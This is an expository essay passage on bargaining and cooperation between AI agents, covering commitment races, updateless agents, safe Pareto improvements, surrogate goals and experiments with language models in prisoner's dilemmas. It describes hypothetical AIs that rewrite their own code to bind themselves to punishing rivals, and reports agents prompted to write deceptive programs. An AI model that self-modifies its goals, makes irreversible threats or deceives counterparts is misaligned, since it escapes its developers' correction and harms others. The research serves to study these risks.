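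Row must also have no other chance to make its demand. If it could repeat the demand once after a refusal, it would succeed 35 times in 36 and average a payoff of 5.83. A single encounter makes bargaining easier in this respect, because it limits Row to one try.

### When both agents are sincere

Suppose Row thinks it deserves 6 points because it contributed more, while Column thinks 5 each is fair. Column refuses one time in six, so together they average 8.33 points instead of 10. In general, they lose a fraction 1 − f/d of the prize, where d is Row's demand and f is the share Column thinks is fair for Row. If each thinks it deserves 6, then f is 4, so Column accepts Row's demand only two times in three and they lose a third of the prize.

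Column can't safely exempt honest disagreements from punishment, even though punishing them may seem harsh. If it exempted them, agents would gain by adopting a sincere belief that they deserve more, or by giving their successors that belief.

Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* presents an earlier version of the idea that doesn't use chance. Suppose two agents would get 12 points each by cooperating fully and 8 each without a deal. The first thinks 12 each is fair, but the second thinks it should get 13 and the first 11. If the first agent accepted that split, it would reward the second for thinking it deserves more. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second, because both do better than 8 and the second gets less than the 12 it would have had from an equal split. Yudkowsky's principle is that an agent should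 accept a deal it thinks is unfair only if both sides do worse than they would under a fair one.

*Cooperative Oracles* formalises this and applies it to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. With the payoffs used here, each player wants 2.1 points for itself and 1.7 for the other. Each caps the other's payoff at 1.7 and lowers that cap by 0.1 for every point its own payoff falls below 2.1. In the best outcome that both accept, each cooperates about 83% of the time and gets 1.66 points, which is less than the 2 from full cooperation but far more than the 0 from mutual defection.

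Stuart Armstrong suggested a simpler rule in reply to Yudkowsky's post. Each agent gets what the *other* thinks it deserves, which in this example is 1.7 each. An agent's opinion then affects only its partner's payoff, so it gains nothing by claiming more for itself. Commenters pointed out that a spiteful agent could also harm its partner without lowering its own payoff, and that any agent could threaten to. In the *Cooperative Oracles* version, an agent that becomes greedier also lowers its own payoff, because its partner responds to getting less.

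This is probably the best answer to the worry that agents will fail to cooperate because they disagree about what is fair. If their views are fairly close, they lose only part of the gains. But Yudkowsky assumes that each agent already has an idea of a fair deal, which he calls a "magical" solution, and doesn't say where that idea comes from. The agents also have to bargain in compatible ways. In a later version for programs like FairBot, each program goes through a list of possible deals, skips those it finds unfair, and looks for a proof that the other will accept the next one. The two programs need the same list in the same order, or they may never consider the same deal at the same time.

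### What would the agents need to share?

Agents might settle on a deal that stands out to both of them, as an equal split does when two people divide money. Thomas Schelling proposed this in 1960, and *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes such focal points as an alternative to rules derived from axioms like Nash's. Yudkowsky hoped that agents would all converge on a "Galactic Schelling Point" if they lost out by making self-serving claims about fairness.

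For this to work, the agents have to notice the same features of the situation and expect each other to notice them. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser might both think of an equal split, but one might mean half the galaxies and the other half the metal. Capable agents would probably know much of the same mathematics, and the Nash solution has a good claim to stand out within it. Kıbrıs describes several quite different bargaining games that lead to this solution, including one in which two very patient players take turns making offers. This gives some reason to expect agreement, but it doesn't settle the choice for an agent that prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and knows that its partner has heard of both.

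The 2024 formal version of the handshake argument handles the problem by having each agent check that the other ranks joint outcomes the same way, so it assumes the agreement the agents need. Two AIs from the same developer might well share a ranking, but there is little reason to expect this of AIs with unrelated goals and different origins.

Ranking outcomes by total points also requires a common unit. If you multiply all Row's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by ten, Row still makes the same choices. But the total is now 22 if both cooperate and 29 if Row exploits Column, so exploitation ranks higher. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions avoid this problem, because rescaling a player's payoffs doesn't change the deal.

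If the agents disagree about the rule, they could bargain over it. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), van Damme has each player name a bargaining rule. If the rules lead to different deals, the players drop every deal that gives someone more than their own rule gives them, then apply their rules to the deals that are left. They repeat this until the rules lead to the same deal.

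In the tariff negotiation, the EU names the Nash solution and asks for 0.67. The country names Kalai–Smorodinsky and asks for 0.62. They then drop any deal that gives either side more than it asked for. The Nash solution still gives the EU 0.67, because the deal it selects is still available. But Kalai–Smorodinsky depends on the best each side could get, which has changed, so it now gives the country only 0.60, then 0.59 in the next round, and so on down to the 0.58 it would have got under the Nash solution.

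Van Damme proved that, among rules that meet a few shared conditions, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. In *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, Trockel (2002) designed a similar game that works for any number of players and lets them name any rule.

These results make the Nash solution look less arbitrary, but the players have to accept the procedure first. In the procedure that Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) study in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, players reach the Nash solution if they can't revise their claims, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they can revise them freely. An agent that prefers one of these solutions would therefore argue for the procedure that leads to it. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, found that van Damme's procedure can also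 produce inefficient deals and proposed a modified version, so the agents would also have to agree on which version to use.

Clifton worries about a similar regress when two sides must first agree on each one's chances of winning a war. An agent might also try to avoid the argument by binding itself to a demand before its partner does. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) instead looks for changes to a game that help everyone without settling which equilibrium they will play.

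### Three agents and one prize

Barasz and colleagues expected bargaining to be even harder with more than two agents. They imagined three agents that can read each other's code and must divide a fixed prize, which they lose unless a majority agrees on a split.

Suppose the prize is 12 points. A, B and C could take 4 each, but A and B would do better to cut C out and take 6 each. C could then offer B 7 points and keep 5, which both prefer. Two agents can always overturn a division in this way, because at least one agent gets something, and the other two can split that agent's share between them. Even if the agents predicted each other perfectly, some pair would want to change any division they chose. Yudkowsky's coalition of 20 superintelligences would face a larger version of the same problem.

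Ray and Vohra (2024) extend Nash's approach to groups in which some members can threaten to leave together. They treat what each smaller coalition could get as a limit on the deals the whole group can make. They apply the same test to each coalition, since a pair that breaks away could itself split. Like the other rules, this one helps only if the agents accept it. Three agents could keep to 4 points each if they all refused any deal that excluded one of them, but they would already have to agree that excluding someone was unfair.

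## Can early commitments wreck cooperation?

If agents can't agree on a deal, each may try to commit to the one it prefers before the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose Row commits to a lottery in which it exploits Column 60% of the time and both cooperate the other 40%, and to defecting if Column refuses the lottery. Row would get 2.6 points on average and Column 0.2. If Column learns of this before committing to anything, it does best to accept, because refusing would get it 0. But Column would like to do the same to Row. If both commit before learning of the other's commitment, the two commitments are incompatible, so both defect and get 0.

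Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how this could happen to any agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and they give in to credible threats themselves. The race develops in four steps:

1. An agent that learns of another's firm commitment does best to yield to it.
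2. An agent therefore gains by committing first, provided that the other finds out in time.
3. The other agent can work this out too, so each wants to commit before it learns what the other has done.
4. If both commit in ignorance of each other, their commitments may clash, and neither can back out.

In the version of Chicken used earlier, a driver gets 1 if only the other swerves, −1 for swerving alone and −10 in a crash. If neither driver commits, both swerve and get 0. Row believes with probability y that Column is still undecided and would swerve after seeing Row throw out its steering wheel. Committing is then worth y − 10(1 − y) to Row, and waiting is worth −(1 − y), so committing is better if y is above 0.9. If each driver is 95% sure that the other is undecided, both commit and get −10, because each correctly calculated its best choice from a mistaken belief about the other.

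Which agent wins depends on how much each knows about the other when it commits, and the first to commit by the clock may still lose. An agent that thinks hard about its rival may work out that the rival is bound to stand firm, in which case it does best to yield. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought things through. Kokotajlo points out that the agents would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but each gains by committing early.

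In his most worrying example, two AIs that don't want to exploit anyone think about game theory for a while, then change their own code so that they will resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they end up in all-out war.

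People rarely get into such fights, but Kokotajlo thinks AIs might do so more easily. An AI can bind itself by altering its code, while few people could sincerely commit to lifelong revenge on a whim. An AI may also convince others more easily that it is bound, and have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He thinks the stakes justify much more thought, though he doesn't claim that disaster is the likely outcome.

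### Who gives in to a commitment?

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. He would follow his rule for dividing a prize, refusing unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable, no matter how early the other agent committed to them.

Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle the problem well, but he was less sure about the AIs people will build. If asked today for a theory of rationality, most experts would offer causal or evidential decision theory, or tell each player to make the best response to the others. An AI might also adopt one of these approaches early in its development, since they work well when no other agents are around. By the time it could adopt something better, it might already be in a race to commit first.

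Wei Dai, who proposed the merging of AIs described earlier, doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai couldn't see how to turn that into a general decision theory. He suggested that perhaps everyone will just try to win the races as cleverly as they can, or mix racing with trading.

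Yudkowsky then conceded that there was "some basic structural issue here which I don't know how to resolve". He had described what a solution should look like but could not derive one from first principles. This is a significant gap in the handshake argument, which assumes that neither agent gains by committing first.

Kokotajlo later suggested giving an agent a firm rule against letting itself be exploited, alongside its ordinary goals. Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies bargaining between AIs, objected that this deters only exploiters that respond to incentives. An exploiter could reason that compromising to avoid conflict would weaken its bargaining power, and adopt an equally firm rule against compromising. Kokotajlo answered that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited, although others may still hurt it. DiGiovanni agreed, but said this was trivially true and left the hard part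 unsolved. The exploiter isn't obviously stupid, since its commitment may have looked profitable when it made it.

A numerical example supports DiGiovanni. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and firm agents accept a demand for $6 four times in five. Asking them for $6 earns $4.80 on average, while an agent that asks for $5 always gets it. If a share s of the population accepts every demand, asking for $6 earns 6s + 4.8(1 − s) on average, which is more than $5 if s is above 1/6. So an agent that expects to meet enough of these pushovers gains by committing to the higher demand, even though firm agents will punish it by sometimes refusing. Firm agents could punish it more severely by refusing more often, but they would lose more deals.

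Another commenter imagined an opponent that punishes Yudkowsky for having his policy, in proportion to how far his idea of fairness is from its own. Yudkowsky would then have an incentive to adopt the opponent's idea. Yudkowsky denied that superintelligences would compete to be one step more sophisticated than each other. He said he would refuse such an opponent's unfair offers, and the opponent would lose out. The commenter replied that Yudkowsky would lose money by refusing, too. He accepted that superintelligences could follow Yudkowsky's policy, but asked why most of them would.

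Dai also doubted Kokotajlo's hope that AIs will handle threats much better than humans do. People often give in to threats, and governments negotiate with terrorists, so AIs that learn from humans or defer to them may be no better. Kokotajlo agreed, and said a good part of his worry about terrible conflicts was about AIs that defer to people. But he noted that society mostly functions anyway. Most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. This offers some reassurance about AIs that operate among such institutions, though less about strangers who meet only once.

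The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar contest in 1984. Two people share a desert island and can read each other's dispositions perfectly. One becomes someone who always carries out his threats, and uses a bomb to enslave the other. The victim frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then the first man forgets the change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The other refuses, and both die. Parfit thought the victim was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore the threat over the coconut.

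### Updateless agents

An *updateless agent* follows the policy that looked best before it learned what it now knows. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid him after heads. Once you have seen heads, you gain nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

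An updateless agent doesn't need to throw out a steering wheel, because it already follows the policies it would have wanted to commit to. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a lot of commitments at once. If the agent had judged that ignoring threats was the best policy, it would refuse to hand over the coconut, and anyone who could foresee this would have a reason not to threaten it. Some people therefore expect superintelligences to avoid commitment races by being updateless.

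Martín Soto, who had worked on the theory with Abram Demski, argued in 2024 that this doesn't follow. An updateless agent picks the policy that does best according to its *prior*, the beliefs it starts with. Suppose that Row starts out 95% sure that Column will yield to a driver who never swerves. Driving on regardless is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 to Row. Row could instead plan to swerve if it finds that Column is committed, but if Column foresaw this plan, it would have a reason to commit. So Row drives on. If Column started with the same belief about Row, they crash, even if each learns on the way that the other won't swerve. An agent that acted on what it had learned would have swerved and lost only 1 point.

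Soto sees a trade-off. An agent that lets its move depend on what it learns about its rival can avoid a crash, but it also lets the rival influence it. Ignoring that information makes the agent harder to influence, but it then relies entirely on its early beliefs. Even if the agent learns everything first and then decides which information to use, the rival can influence that decision whenever it depends on what the agent has learned.

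Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents can learn whatever they like, because they respond to information in the way their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the trade-off was whether to let an action depend on a piece of information, which the agent has to judge from its prior. Agents with different priors can judge this differently and end up in conflict. Yudkowsky's correction seems right, but it doesn't explain why superintelligences would start from compatible beliefs. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that they could easily perform logical handshakes without falling into commitment races.

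It's also unclear which agents would survive. Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who stake everything on a favourable bet and tend to be ruined sooner than cautious gamblers. Agents that always adapt to others avoid such disasters, but they may lose most of their resources to exploiters.

One response, which *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes, is to let an agent reconsider a commitment it made before it had conceived of some relevant possibility. When the agent becomes aware of the possibility, it revises its prior and uses the revised prior to re-evaluate its plan. This could rescue an AI that committed itself after a few seconds' thought. Soto regards it as a way to choose safer commitments, but doesn't think it removes the trade-off.

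### Committing without looking

A commitment can influence only an agent that learns about it. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that a driver in Chicken could wear a blindfold. The other driver would then gain nothing by throwing out the steering wheel, because the blindfolded driver couldn't see it. Kokotajlo replied that the drivers could still crash if each wrongly expected the other not to wear a blindfold.

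*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, bases a solution on a similar idea. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) The post argues that agents have as much time to think as they need. An agent only has to commit before it simulates the other and sees the other's commitment, and it can delay that simulation until it has finished thinking. Since the other agent can do the same, neither can win by rushing, and each has a reason to choose a demand that will probably be compatible with the other's.

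The post also describes how to limit the damage if the demands overlap slightly. Suppose two agents divide a pie, and each commits to demanding 51%. Each destroys anything the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each agent's loss therefore leads it to punish the other a little more, until both are left with 47%.

More generally, if each demands d per cent, with d above 50, and ends up with x, then

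x = (100 − d) − 0.5(d − x), so x = 200 − 3d.

If both agents demand 51% of the pie, each loses little, but if both demand 60%, each gets only 20%. If both demand two-thirds or more, they destroy the whole pie. The method works only if the agents guess each other's demands fairly accurately, which the author expected superintelligences to do.

The author also had to explain why nobody would turn into a "rock with an ultimatum", an agent so simple that everyone can see it will never bargain. He argued that an intelligent agent can't convince others it has become one before they commit. On April 13, he gave his solution a 75% chance of working. His doubt was that an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later, he reported a potentially fatal flaw.

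The flaw is that an agent could improve its policy by adding an exception to yield to any rock that committed before knowing about the exception. Yielding gets the agent something instead of nothing, and it doesn't encourage anyone to become a rock, since the exception excludes anyone who knew about it. But if agents add this exception, those that commit without knowing about it win, and the race may start again. The author still thought his scheme could stop small overlaps from becoming disasters.

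A reply to the post suggested that rocks might also not win because refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If unfair agents often turned themselves into rocks, others would learn to suspect all rocks and refuse them. The author thought this might be a better argument than his own, but he was unsure whether the refusal would influence agents that may be too simple to predict it, as the argument requires.

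### Safe Pareto improvements

An obvious fix is to let agents withdraw commitments that clash. Under one proposal, each agent must wait before its commitment becomes binding, then confirm or withdraw it depending on what the others have decided. But other agents can exploit a willingness to withdraw. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, considers two AIs that each want to demand 60% of a resource. If one would drop its demand if it clashed with the other's, the other could gain by demanding a lot.

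A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. It keeps their demands the same but makes a clash less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a delegate, who can demand the desert or give it up, with or without an army. If only one country has an army, it invades the other and gets 5, while the other gets −5, so each country does better by raising an army, whatever the other does.

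If both delegates demand the desert with armies, there is a devastating war. The parliaments don't know how their delegates will play, and may not trust themselves to work it out. But they can tell the delegates not to raise armies, and to treat two unarmed demands as if they were as bad as war. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell:

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | What the delegates are told to count without armies | True payoffs without armies |
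|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates now face the same payoffs as they would have with armies, so they have no reason to make different demands. If they would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, each country gets what it would have got before.

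For example, in the game's symmetric equilibrium each delegate demands the desert one time in four, so they go to war one time in sixteen. Each country averages 0.75 points with armies and 1 point under the new instructions. The parliaments don't have to know this. They only need to assume that their delegates never choose a strictly dominated option and that they play two games alike if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of the payoffs. Each parliament also has to make its instruction depend on the other giving the same one. Otherwise, either country could raise an army and get 5 points.

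An ordinary compromise is harder to agree on than a safe improvement. If both parliaments expect the other side to back down, each expects to get 2, and neither will accept a deal that gives it 1. They can still agree on the safe improvement because neither has to give up that expectation. The prisoner's dilemma has a much simpler safe improvement. Both delegates would otherwise defect for certain, so the players only need to instruct both to cooperate.

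The example depends on the countries having a harmless way to act out their conflict. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) finds that letting players also pay each other makes this possible in more games. In the paper's version of Chicken, both players get −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. Player 2 can also concede, which gives 8 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2, but Player 2 would never choose this because swerving is always better.

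Each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper instead of playing directly. They have committed to payoffs halfway between 5 and what the same choices would have earned in the original game. If both write "dare", each gets −2, and if both write "swerve", each gets 4. If only Player 1 writes "dare", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 gives it 3 of the 8 points, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. The players have the same incentives as before, and no pair of answers leaves either of them worse off than in the original game. If they can also sell outsiders a bet on the outcome, such improvements exist in essentially every game that isn't constant-sum.

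### Would agents accept them?

A safe Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off if everyone's demands stay the same. But an agent might refuse one if it fears that its partner will bargain harder once a clash is less dangerous. The agents might also prefer different improvements, which would bring back the problem of choosing a deal.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study when agents would agree. In their example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's. The second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, no meeting happens and both owners get 0. Even if the assistants can read each other's code, each may demand its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other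 to give way.

DiGiovanni and colleagues let each owner submit a program that can renegotiate:

1. If the other program can't renegotiate, it follows its usual strategy.
2. If the other can, it works out what both usual strategies would lead to.
3. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise, each plays its usual strategy.

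Here, both could propose the third slot whenever their first choices clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if an owner is certain nobody will punish a program just for being willing to renegotiate, it always has a program that renegotiates this way and that it likes at least as much as its usual one. Under similar assumptions, each owner is also willing to fall back at least to the outcome in which everyone gets the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example that is 1 each, so the third slot is enough. A stubborn partner gets no more from this fallback than it would have got by giving in completely.

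How much the guarantee helps depends heavily on the game. It doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because some efficient outcomes leave a player with 0 or less, and each player already gets 0 when both defect. If two agents clash over which lottery to play, this result doesn't ensure that they will do better than mutual defection.

The fallback can also encourage greed. Without it, an assistant that demands its favourite slot might get 0. With it, the assistant gets 3 if the other gives way and 1 if not, while giving way never gets it more than 1 against a stubborn partner. Both would then have good reason to demand their favourites every time. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent will want to know that agreeing to the improvement doesn't make its partner demand more. The simplest condition, which the Center calls *participation independence*, is that the partner makes the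 same demand as it would have made if the agent had refused.

An agent can check this only if it can tell how its partner would have acted in a situation that didn't arise. That requires the same kind of insight as a logical handshake, and current methods for verifying which model is running don't provide it. Safe Pareto improvements therefore reduce how much agents have to agree on, but the agents still need insight into each other's decisions. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency can also make things worse, because an aggressive commitment becomes more attractive when others can verify it.

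### The current research agenda

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a plan for further research on safe Pareto improvements. The Center expects advanced AIs to use them by default, but worries that early AIs or their developers will accidentally rule them out first.

An early commitment could, for example, prevent an AI from using a *surrogate goal*. An AI could give its successor an extra goal, such as preventing some otherwise harmless event, so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor can threaten to cause that event instead. If the successor gives in to these threats just as often as it would to ordinary ones, the threatener loses nothing by switching, and carrying out a threat does far less damage. But developers might have forbidden their AI to change its values without human approval, as a reasonable precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then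 wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve the surrogate goal.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer options, and whether giving them material on safe Pareto improvements helps. It also wants to find out whether the results of DiGiovanni and colleagues still hold when one agent commits before another or can't verify exactly how its partner would have acted. It hopes to persuade AI companies to keep the option of safe Pareto improvements open where this takes little effort. Its researchers hope to hand over some of the theoretical work to AI systems, although they have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these concepts.

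It is hard to say when an AI should adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests that an AI may have to adopt one before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If it decides what to demand before adopting the goal, it may demand too much, because it would not yet lose anything if someone carried out a threat against that goal. If that is right, developers who want their AIs to bargain this way can't safely wait until a conflict is near.

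## Do more capable AI systems cooperate more?

Yudkowsky expects agents much smarter than people to find some way out of mutual defection, even if nobody can yet say what it is. Martín Soto, who doubted that updateless agents would avoid commitment races, thinks this extrapolates from the wrong kind of problem. He accepts that superintelligences will probably do many things that look impossible to people. But he argues that getting better at Go helps a player beat a human, whose skill stays fixed, and doesn't help it beat a copy of itself, because the copy improves just as much (unless one side has a winning strategy that a real computer could play).

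Soto argues that reaching an efficient outcome is more like playing Go against a copy of yourself. Smarter agents can think of more reliable ways to trust each other, but each can also think of better ways to trick the other and take a bit more. The conclusion that they will cooperate assumes that the first ability grows faster than the second. The comparison with Go isn't perfect, because an agent that wants its partner's trust can help the partner inspect it, which no Go opponent does. But Soto is right that the assumption needs more support than a general faith in clever agents.

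Experiments with language models provide some evidence, since the models differ a lot in ability and researchers can have them play any game.

### Playing against a stranger

In one-shot dilemmas, newer models cooperate less than older ones. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma. The recent models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. GPT-4o sometimes identified defection as the dominant move but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable", so at least some of its cooperation was a mistake.

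Earlier studies found that models trained to reason step by step cooperate less than other models. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect whether or not they reason first. They speculate that this is because developers now train nearly all models on text written by reasoning models.

The evidence from repeated games is more mixed. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than humans, while the newer Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated. But a forum post, *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, reports the opposite trend. In about 10,000 games between more than 100 models, larger models defected less than smaller ones in the same series. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the one-shot results, because a player that expects more rounds can have a selfish reason to cooperate.

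The one-shot results are only weak evidence against the logical handshake, because the models knew nothing about how their partners decided and so couldn't make their own choices depend on it. An advocate of the handshake would expect a capable agent to defect in that position. The results are stronger evidence against the hope that AI systems will cooperate out of goodwill as they get smarter, at least when they are told to maximise their own points.

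### When the rules make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games in four ways. In one version, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In another, they changed partners every round but could look up each partner's record. In the other two, the models proposed mediators or contracts, voted on the proposals, and then decided whether to use the winning one.

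The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users keep switching to whichever models score best.

| Change to the game | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Records of past play | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
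| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all four changes can sustain full cooperation if the records are detailed enough, so the gaps in the middle column reflect how well the models used each change. The models did worse with more information about their partners, achieving only 23% of the gain when the records also covered how a partner's earlier partners had behaved.

The stronger models generally did better. With a mediator available, Gemini 3 Flash achieved 87% of the possible gain and GPT-4o only 24%, partly because GPT-4o often failed to hand its decision to the mediator. So greater ability seems to help agents use a cooperative arrangement once they have one, but the handshake is supposed to work without one.

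### Telling models that they think alike

Kundu and colleagues came closer to testing a logical handshake. They had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X ranging from 0 to 100. Without this information, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

With it, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and its reasoning tended to follow causal decision theory, treating the other agent's choice as out of its control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at the highest scores.

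The models seem to have cooperated because they calculated that it would raise their own scores. In this version of the game, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player gains 2, so the threshold for b, the chance that the other player makes the same switch, is a half instead of a third. The researchers then raised the other player's gain from 2 points to 5 and to 9, which lowers the threshold to a fifth and a ninth. Three of the five models they retested cooperated almost fully once similarity scores reached 10% to 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or by 10 made little difference, as expected for a player that maximises its average score. In their written reasoning, the models mostly discussed their own points and hardly ever the common good.

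But the models cooperated on far too little evidence that they were similar. Three of them sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Five models were shown scores based on coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that these scores were meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

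The same problem arose when the models played each other using scores the researchers had actually measured. The models defected almost every time when the score came from how often two models agreed on hard exam questions. When only the score was changed, to one from a personality test or moral dilemmas, the same models achieved about 72% of the possible gain. To exploit them, a defector would only have to get a high score reported.

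A model might also cooperate with a copy because it favours its own kind. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested this in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, using seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the stranger's choices were equally correlated with their own. Superrationality predicts this result, and favouritism explains little of the cooperation.

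Similarity may also matter when nobody assigns it a score. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* reports on 276 pairs of models playing eight games. Pairs that represented information more similarly inside their networks cooperated significantly more, even after the researchers allowed for differences in performance. This could happen without the models noticing the similarity, because two models that process a game in the same way may find it easier to coordinate.

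*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers a theory of how an agent could use its similarity to another agent without being told about it. It describes agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. If such an agent predicts that it will cooperate, it takes this as evidence that a similar agent will cooperate too. Researchers have since reported that language models that plan ahead reach stable cooperation in simple dilemmas, although the models could infer their similarity from earlier interactions.

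### What do the models think about Newcomb's problem?

An agent that accepts causal decision theory won't cooperate just because its partner reasons the same way, so it matters which theory capable models favour. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more. Oesterheld and others had already found the same trend using a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. A more recent comparison found a correlation of about 0.8 between ability on these problems and a preference against the causal answers across many developers' models, and 0.97 among Anthropic's models. Evidential and functional decision theory mostly give the same answers to these questions, so the trend doesn't show which of the two the models prefer.

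This is some of the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side. The handshake argument requires a capable agent to be willing to let its choice depend on how its partner decides. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously guarantee that willingness, but more capable models do seem more willing.

Nobody knows why capability predicts this preference, though. Capable models might just be better at applying a preference that all models share, but general ability still predicted preference after the researchers controlled for how well each model understood the particular problem. The preference could also come from training on text from forums such as LessWrong, where the causal answer is unpopular, or on the output of other models that learned from such text. The preferences can be shallow. One user found that Claude Fable normally takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but takes only one when told to ignore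 what most philosophers think.

If the trend comes from better reasoning, it should continue in more capable systems. If it comes from the training text, a superintelligence trained differently might not share it.

### Models that read each other's strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether language models can tell what a program will do by reading it. They collected 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they also replaced the other names with meaningless strings. Reasoning before answering improved accuracy a lot, in Mistral Small's case from 40% to 80% on the original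 programs.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better. The test is still much easier than a handshake. The programs weren't written to fool the reader, and the models had to predict how a program treats someone who always cooperates, while a handshake requires predicting how it responds to you.

The researchers then had Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write its own programs. Each program received its opponent's code and played a ten-round game. Both sides then saw the results and could rewrite their programs, for ten versions in all. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to also avoid deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

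The deceptive agents wrote programs with misleading features, but didn't score much better than their opponents. In a simulation of the repeated prisoner's dilemma where successful types spread, populations could end up either all cooperative or all deceptive. In another game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain score-maximisers took over.

This is mildly encouraging for cooperation, but repetition could explain most of it. The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first version. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents switched to simple strategies like tit for tat, which respond to earlier moves and don't need to read code.

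Michael Glass's *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* replaces the programs with short texts in plain English. One player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally or takes them all. A language model reads both players' texts and makes this choice by following the dictator's text. Extra units are worth less the more a player has, so a dictator who takes everything gains about 0.7 points, while the other player loses 3.4.

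Nine strategies played every opponent in both roles. Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, much as FairBot does, won with 59.1 points. The strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and the one that always takes came last with 40.4. Conditional cooperation does well when every player can read the others' strategies and must follow its own as written.

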